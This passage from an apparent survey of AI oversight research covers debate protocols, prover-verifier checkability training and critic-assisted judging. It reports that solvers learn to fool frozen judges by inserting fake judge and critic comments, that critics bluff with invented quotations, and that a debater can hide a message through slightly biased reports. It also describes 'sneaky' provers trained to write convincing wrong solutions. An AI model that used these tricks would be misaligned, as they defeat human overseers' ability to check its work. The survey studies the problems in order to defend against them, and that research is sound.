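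The second half doesn't depend on stability, so an honest prover can lose its reward if its argument is unstable, but a dishonest prover can't benefit from instability. Developers could also detect failed training by checking whether the prover's average reward falls below a known level. But the guarantee applies to averages, so the judge's verdict on a particular question may still be wrong.

Many correct arguments are not stable. The protocol's designers suggest having debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and using debate only for claims that rest on noisy evidence. For software, the prover would have to supply overlapping tests so that the argument for a program didn't depend on any single test. Relying on overlapping evidence is reasonable for claims about medicine or social science. It is less reassuring for the booking program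 from the first section, because a single missed case makes that program wrong.

An unstable argument can become stable if the prover adds independent evidence for each subclaim, but the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If one laboratory invented the data for all three caffeine trials, the majority vote would offer no protection. Extra evidence also increases the computation required, because the estimator has to evaluate every combination of true and false subclaims. There are 8 combinations for three trials and about 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred. Citing more studies may therefore make the argument safer but the estimate impossible to compute, unless the prover can arrange the studies into small groups.

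### Is the estimator a trained verifier?

An estimator does much the same job as the verifier in a prover–verifier game. Both assign probabilities to a prover's claims, and the prover gains from their mistakes. Unlike the verifier, which is a weak model that its developers trust, an estimator is a strong debater that nobody has to trust. The first half of the theorem protects an honest prover even if the estimator misreports its probabilities.

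They also learn from different feedback. In the game designed by Anil and colleagues, every training problem needs a ground-truth label. An estimator has no such labels and learns instead from the judge's rulings at the end of debates and from contradictions between its own estimates.

The order of play is reversed too. Anil and colleagues' verifier commits to a rule first, and the prover looks for weaknesses in it. In prover–estimator debate the prover commits first and the estimator adapts, so the designers recommend several estimator updates for each prover update. As a result, the estimator only needs probabilities that this particular prover can't distinguish from the truth. Those probabilities may be badly wrong in ways that this prover can't detect but a different one might. A developer who wants a checker to use after training would do better with a verifier trained to withstand many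 provers.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train an estimator. Its proof builds one by repeatedly correcting the errors that the prover can detect, but each correction uses the true answers, which are infeasible to compute. This shows that a small enough estimator exists, but whether ordinary training would find it is an empirical question.

### The first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to answer this question using Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, in both roles. They used QuALITY, the reading questions from the judge-training experiments. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. A larger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

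Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score against the larger model's true-or-false labels. The prover trained by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator misjudged and for splits that led to correct answers.

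Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model barely changed. Guan and Hou also tried versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but their rewards stayed near zero and their Brier scores were just as noisy. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

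A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator had access to the story but gave probabilities near 50% at every level. When subclaims are this incoherent, a label for one is weak evidence about whether the original answer is right, so neither model can learn much from it.

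Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is "structural" and not a result of small scale. They argue that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that gradient-based training will find the intended behaviour. That is correct, and the theorem's proof allows for it, but their experiment can't show that this gap between incentives and training caused the failure. On the stated schedule, the 1-billion-parameter prover had at most 20 rounds of updates. Results from a prover that hardly changed don't show what a well-trained one would do, and they give little support to the abstract's statement that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator.

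Their set-up also differs from the original protocol in ways that matter:

| | Original protocol | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's role | An untrusted opponent that loses what the prover earns | A "trusted agent" trained to be well calibrated |
| Estimator's feedback | Contradictions between its estimates, and the judge's ruling on the last claim | A label from a larger model for each subclaim used in training |
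| Expected reward of a dishonest prover | At most about zero if it is always wrong, more if it is sometimes right | Negative |
| Stability | Small errors in subclaims barely affect the main claim | Repeated checks of the final claim, with a majority vote |

With a trusted estimator that learns from labels, the experiment is closer to a prover–verifier game with recursive arguments than to the protocol in the theorem. Repeated checks make the judge's ruling less noisy but don't make a fragile argument stable. A prover reward near zero would not contradict the theorem, since a prover that is usually wrong should earn close to zero.

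Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were shallow, that they used no examples with deliberately hidden flaws, and that nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent subclaims. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no results for either. They also don't report the trained system's final-answer accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues had more success on the same dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which they first trained to imitate debate transcripts. Their debaters only had to write speeches, which is easier than splitting claims, but a model of that size can evidently learn something from debate. Guan and Hou sensibly plan to make the larger model's labels less noisy first, then collect coherent subclaims and train the estimator on them, and only then return to joint training. For now, their result mainly shows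 that small models can't learn all of these skills at once from a noisy reward, and it leaves open whether an estimator can defeat obfuscated arguments.

### Accurate reports with a hidden aim

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that even if training made every debater report accurately, a debater could still use the debate for another purpose. The paper studies the doubly-efficient protocol for noisy judgments, in which Alice states a probability at each step. Because human ratings vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can choose the direction of her errors.

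In one example, a debate has to settle whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can win with accurate evidence while consistently choosing pieces that hint at neglect. In the mathematical version, she slightly raises every probability she reports if the hidden message is "yes" and slightly lowers it if the message is "no". No single report is far enough off for Bob to object, but together they reveal the message.

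The amount of information leaked grows with *Δ*²*T*, where *Δ* is the size of the shift and *T* the number of steps, until the message is fully revealed. With the protocol's constants and *K* = 1, Alice can safely shift each probability by up to 1/2,400. At that size, a yes-or-no message would need about 6 million steps to come through clearly. The leak is slow, but the protocol is meant for very long computations, and an argument in ordinary language leaves far more room for slanted choices than a number does.

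The proposed remedy lets Bob object to a consistent bias across a window of recent steps, even if each step passes by itself. A larger window catches smaller biases. In the theorem, an unbiased Alice with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to check the whole window, and under the theorem's constants the window must cover more than 256 steps before it is guaranteed to catch any bias that the ordinary check permits. The remedy also addresses only this one way of sending a message.

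Prover–estimator debate has a similar weakness. The prover chooses how to split each claim and which subclaim to pursue, and the estimator's probabilities don't limit what else those choices convey. The protocol's designers list information hidden in subclaims as an open problem.

### Replacing the estimates with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) found that the second debater doesn't need to give probabilities. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

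Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so checking one of them at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Instead, he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

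The sensitivity measure is the same as the stability number *ρ* in prover–estimator debate, and is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers. If the answer is false, each round keeps a false subclaim in play with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so over *d* rounds the judge catches the false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>d</sup>. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. Just under 300 repeated debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time, whereas the complete argument could contain 99³, or about 970,000, final claims.

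This is a clear improvement on the earlier protocol because the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while the estimator in the earlier protocol has to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they report no experiments.

Delicate arguments still fail. If the limit is below 4, Alice loses with her four-part argument that 8,051 is prime, but an honest debater who used the same argument for 8,053 would lose too. Li and colleagues prove that if a protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, the number of judgments needed to settle a question reliably must grow in proportion to *ρ*<sup>d</sup>. Their own protocol matches that rate, so no other protocol of this kind could do much better on the same argument.

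The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single honest checker. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. When the rule for combining subclaims is simple, as with a majority vote, an ordinary program could replace him. His checks then resemble those of Chen and colleagues' single-prover method, whose robustness condition is a special case of low sensitivity. The protocol ignores Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol that used this ability could do better.

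## Would checkable solutions make debates easier to judge?

Prover–estimator debate and its successors change the rules of a debate so that the judge can handle a long argument. A developer could instead train the model to write solutions that a weak reader can check, and then hold the debate. The main method for this is checkability training, which Kirchner and colleagues introduced in 2024. It alternates between training a small verifier to grade solutions and training a large prover to write them.

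They wanted to correct a side effect of ordinary training. Rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made it more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. A debate judge would probably struggle with such solutions too.

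### How checkability training works

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has three steps:

1. A fresh verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers. It learns to score a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem.
2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that score highly. As the sneaky prover, it should write incorrect ones that score highly.
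3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts again from the original models.

Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

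A sneaky solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore earns 0.8 if its answer is wrong and loses 0.8 if its answer is right. A solution that scores below average loses 1 whether its answer is right or wrong, so both provers have a strong reason to be convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave each prover the verifier's score when its answer fitted its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing. The verifier did not improve steadily from round to round, probably because the two provers settled into different styles and it could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Late in this training, a very small classifier could still easily guess which prover had written a solution. With the better reward, its guesses were close to chance by the last round.

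### What verifiers and people gained

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues froze them and trained new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. These attackers generally needed more training to beat verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, every version after the first withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. A verifier a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of the five rounds.

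The sneaky solutions also became subtler. An early one, about a lemonade stall, speculated about the seller's relatives. A later one calculated how much two flatmates should each pay to paint 1,150 square feet if a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Every step was sensible except the division, which gave 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so the solution had them buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75.

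In the main human test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds at most per solution. As training progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

The evidence about people and sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell on solutions from later rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small verifier also tend to fool people. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

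The training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds of training, and the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen settings could be responsible, but they suspect that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If they are right, developers would have to choose a new verifier as their provers grow.

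### Avoiding the legibility tax with a translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Part of the tax may be avoidable. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write clearly also affected how it reasoned. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason without that pressure and training a second to rewrite the result clearly. They also worried that pressure on the reasoning could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

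Kim and Lee built such a system from small models. They trained a solver, Llama 2 7B, only to get correct answers, then froze it. A translator, starting from the same base model, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the right one so it can avoid it.

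| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, in Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost bound to match the solver's. It is less clear whether its solutions are easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human test. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The single prover's poor result may also exaggerate the tax, because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap.

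A translator also rewrites wrong solutions and could make them more convincing. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, a faithful translator that receives a wrong answer has to trick the verifier, as the sneaky one does. To discourage this, their training reward penalises a translation for scoring above average when the answer is wrong. But the penalty for scoring below average is 2, and the penalty for scoring above average is always smaller because the reward compares only four translations at a time. The translator therefore still does best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

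### Five layers, from solver to judge

A developer could put a debate after the translator and verifier, which gives a stack of five layers:

| Layer | What it passes on | What it would train on |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | A solution, in whatever form it finds easiest | Problems with known answers |
| Translator | The same answer with a justification that a weak reader can check | The verifier's scores, with known answers |
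| Trained verifier | Only the solutions it scores highly | Correct, incorrect and sneaky solutions with labels |
| Critic | The solution with its strongest objection | Sneaky solutions, then debates |
| Judge | A decision to accept or reject | Nothing if frozen, or debates with labels |

No published study appears to have run the whole stack, so it remains a proposal.

For the booking program from the first section, the solver might write one dense function. The translator could split it into named checks, one for the booking before a request and one for the booking after it. This would make the missing check easy to see, and the verifier might reject the program immediately. If it didn't, the critic could point to the gap and give the request for 9:00 to 12:00 as an example, and the judge would have only a few lines to read. The developer would have to deploy the translated program, not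 the original, because the other layers would have checked only the translation.

Checkable solutions should help the debate as well as the verifier, because a critic can dispute one step and the judge can rule on it without following the rest of the solution. This matters most when critics have little space. Kenton and colleagues limited their critics to 150 words.

There is some evidence that clear reasoning helps weak checkers, at least in mathematics. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. Across the 12 open models whose reasoning was tested, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th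 for usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which was also among the three most accurate, ranked first.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether the reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the small models raised fewer false alarms about the models whose reasoning had been more useful. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for length. They think the small models lacked the necessary facts, which can't be derived from the reasoning. A translator might therefore help less in science, where a critic with the relevant knowledge could be more valuable. These findings are correlations between models, so they don't show that rewriting a solution would make it easier to check.

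*Theoria* (2026) is the closest design to the stack, but it doesn't include debate. Its solver writes an answer in ordinary language, and a formalizer, which does the translator's job, converts the answer into a series of small steps, adding every premise before the step that uses it. Several specialised judges then audit the steps. If a judge finds a fault, a filter screens out pedantic objections before the system tries a limited number of repairs or gives up. The design treats both the solver and the formalizer as untrusted, and the formalizer can reject a solution that relies on a false fact before any judge sees it.

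### Training critics on sneaky solutions

If the verifier works well, nearly every solution that reaches the critic is correct. A critic trained only on these solutions would rarely see a real error and could learn to rely on false objections. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training critics on subtle errors from the sneaky prover. Each of the sneaky prover's solutions is known to have a wrong answer, but the location of the mistake isn't labeled.

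*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by planting errors in known places. A "sneaky generator" takes a correct solution and replaces one step with a faulty one. To check that the new step does harm, another model tries several times to finish the solution from each version of the step. The researchers keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The critic then gains or loses a point for each step it judges. Some of the steps are correct, so it can't win by objecting to everything.

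After two rounds, the critic's average accuracy on a benchmark of mathematical reasoning steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The second round's result depended on how well the opponents were matched. In one version, the generator fooled the current critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Pairing the same generator with an older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, produced the better result. A developer who trains critics on sneaky solutions would similarly need to adjust the difficulty of the solutions as the critics improve.

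Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had the critic check other models' steps as they solved mathematics problems. The models rewrote the steps it rejected, which usually led to more correct answers. But the researchers did not test whether the critic could persuade a judge, as a critic in a debate must. Kenton and colleagues' critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions but made slow progress at convincing their frozen judge.

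A critic can also condemn a wrong solution for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed this risk in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a verifier to grade mathematical proofs. If they rewarded it only for matching experts' scores, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof a low score and inventing the flaws. They trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's feedback to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as graded by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate.

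This is the largest system so far that resembles part of the stack. A proof generator learned from the verifier's scores, and its new proofs gave the verifier harder examples. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human labels entirely. The meta-verifier acts much like a debate judge, since it rules on specific objections. But no model is trained to defend wrong proofs, and one final model both writes and checks proofs, so the system doesn't show that a weaker verifier could oversee an untrusted prover.

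### What a shared blind spot would cost

A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows what the last layers might add. Suppose that 20 of 100 solutions are wrong, and that the verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The critic and judge then debate every solution that passes, and accept 90% of the right ones. The debate catches 70% of the remaining errors in the first version of the stack, but only 30% in the second, where it tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the verifier.

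| Checks | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Verifier only | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| Verifier, then a debate that catches 70% of remaining errors | 68.4 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| Verifier, then a debate that catches 30% of remaining errors | 68.4 | 1.4 | 2.0% |

The verifier catches most of the wrong solutions in both versions. The debate removes another 1.4 wrong solutions in the first version and only 0.6 in the second, and it rejects 7.6 right ones in each. If the debate caught less than 10% of the remaining errors, a larger share of the accepted solutions would be wrong, because it rejects 10% of the right ones.

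The assumption that the verifier passes 10% of wrong solutions roughly matches the results of an experiment in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet knew that it faced a smaller model and had to keep its defence convincing. Sonnet's strategies were prompted, and a prover trained against the verifier might get more wrong answers accepted.

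The more uncertain assumption is how much the blind spots overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

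Suppose the debate would wrongly accept 30% of all 20 wrong solutions if it saw them. With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 and no correlation, 3% of wrong solutions pass both checks, as in the first version of the stack. In the second version, 7% pass both, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29.

That is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured when they had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25. At that level, the debate would catch only about 36% of the verifier's errors, and 1.8% of accepted solutions would be wrong. The pessimistic version of the stack therefore looks more realistic than the optimistic one.

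Stronger models may share even more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. With the error rates in the calculation, the correlation can be at most 0.51, and at that level debate would catch none of the errors that the verifier missed.

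Using models from different companies may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different providers as between three Gemini models. But the average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. If the correlation between the verifier and the debate were that low, the debate would catch about 60% of the verifier's errors, and 1.1% of accepted solutions would be wrong. A small trained verifier followed by a debate judged by a stronger model might come closer to that result than two checks by similar models.

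These correlations come from models that read the same material separately, and a debate could do better or worse. A good critic might point out an error that the judge would have missed alone. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake themselves. A critic that also makes the mistake would not point it out. Training provers against the verifier could also increase the overlap in errors, because the errors that get through would be the most convincing ones. The pilot with sneaky solutions suggests that such errors can fool quite different readers.

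A developer can measure how much the two checkers' errors overlap on problems with known answers, and can detect some of the overlap without labels. Gorbett and colleagues show both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "the program handles every request correctly" and "the program mishandles some request". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. This test misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the overlap.

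### Why forcing solutions into numbered steps backfired

Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate reduced reward hacking, also tried to make solutions easier to check without a critic. They told the solver to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalised it for breaking the format. They expected the judge to find small steps easier to evaluate. But the solver's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster as training continued. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for mathematics.

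The result gives some reason to doubt that combining the methods would help, but it is stronger evidence against prompting for a format than against checkability training. The researchers chose the format in advance, and a solution can follow it without being any easier to check. Checkability training prescribes no format. It rewards the prover for whatever helps the verifier recognise correct solutions, and it keeps training the verifier on wrong solutions that look equally clear. Kenton and colleagues' judge was frozen, so it could not learn that a neatly numbered solution might still be wrong. They also requested "exceptionally legible" reasoning in their usual prompt, so the numbered steps had less room to improve on it.

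If the researchers are right about capacity, a separate translator should avoid the lower peak, because the solver could reason in its own way. It might not prevent the faster decline, because a translator trained against a frozen judge can learn to exploit that judge just as a solver can. The stack therefore still depends on retraining the verifier or a critic that exposes the tricks.

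## Does a critic protect a verifier that is not trained?

A developer who has no labels can't retrain a verifier, but can leave it frozen and train a critic to point out errors the verifier would miss. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed test of this approach in August 2026. They expect that as models improve, it will hold up better than updating the verifier, because the critic gets stronger along with the solver, but they did not compare the two approaches.

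### How the experiment worked

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, was both the solver and the critic, with separate prompts for the two roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them by itself. The solver started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model graded a stronger one.

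In each debate, the solver wrote one solution and the critic wrote one critique. Both could reason privately first, but the judge read only their final text. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was right, and the votes determined how the two players split the reward. In the main comparison, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results and to train a separate solver directly on correct answers, as an upper bound for comparison.

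Debate training was slower than training the solver alone. Half of each batch trained the model to criticise instead of solve, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

### Measuring reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let *a* be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. If *p* is the share of all solutions that are correct and *q* the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, then

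$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The next table uses invented figures for 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
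| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

The second judge was right 72% of the time, but a judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time. The MCC reveals this weakness, and it also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject too much.

The researchers treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. The judge doesn't change during training, so its verdicts can get worse only because the players' text has changed. This could happen without reward hacking, since a better solver may make subtler mistakes. But if the solver's reward rises while its accuracy falls, it must be getting rewarded for something other than right answers.

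### What the critic prevented

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

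In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities. It wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the total over all cases is 704. The solution included comments from an imaginary judge, who said "Good logic", and an imaginary critic, who agreed, and the real judge accepted it.

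With a trained critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the habit of impersonation. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and based its answer on a boundary case. The critic explained in under 100 words that this case could not occur, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

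The critic also learned to quibble, such as about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. It was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Late in training it rarely conceded, because it earned reward only when the judge voted against the solver.

### How much accuracy it added

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. As the first section showed, the critic closed 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the answer key. This percentage is quite uncertain, because the gain is only two points and the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the true peak with a critic were 73.7%, the bottom of the researchers' 95% interval, and the other two figures were exact, the share would be 23%. The researchers put the probability that the peak was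 higher with a critic than without one at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The levelling-off matters more than the peak accuracy because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. If they train a solver without a critic for too long, it gets worse while its rising reward makes it look better.

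Kenton and colleagues also found that the ability to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones widened only a little for the model trained against the judge. A trick that exploits the judge may work on any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. The solver could therefore learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, then use it on every problem.

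### A weaker judge and misleading prompts

In another test, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge sooner. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as in two-turn debates with the normal judge. In early tests, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already staying accurate without one.

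The transcripts are less encouraging, because with the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Catching the invented quotations would not require training the judge, because a simple program could do it, as one did in the QuALITY debates. False claims of mathematical errors would be harder to catch.

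The researchers also tried telling the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. The solver's accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic. They suspect that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward. When they also told the critic to mislead the weak judge, the critic invented errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates.

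This is a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency the model has already learned. Kenton and colleagues warn that two debaters that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Their method relies on starting with models that don't collude.

### Keeping the critic brief

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured long critiques. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debates, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

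The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes, whereas the solver has to anticipate every objection. The researchers partly welcome this. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as it makes the solver more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

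But a word limit also shortens honest explanations. The critic could describe the failing request in the first section's booking program in one sentence, but a subtle error in a long proof may take several hundred words to explain. A judge that sees only part of that explanation may accept the proof. The researchers list finding a less restrictive way to balance the game as one of their main goals.

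### When the judge rejects correct solutions

The project whose critic learned to call every solution wrong had a similar design but a different result. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and its judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Although the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, the solver's final accuracy on new problems was between those of a solver trained without a critic and one trained on the answer key.

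In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke last and learned to exploit this. It first said that the solution appeared correct, then rejected it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the same problem developed more slowly. These results come from one training run of each kind, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

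The solver in this project could improve while the judge got worse because the solver learned from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. The last judge in the table of invented figures accepts 20% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, so correct solutions still get more reward on average. A critic that attacks everything lowers the reward for all solutions, and the solver can do little about this except be right more often. Without a critic, the solver's tricks earn reward directly and can replace correct answers.

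This must have a limit, because if the critic won every debate, every attempt would get zero reward and the solver could not learn which attempts were better. That may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, but neither team tested this explanation.

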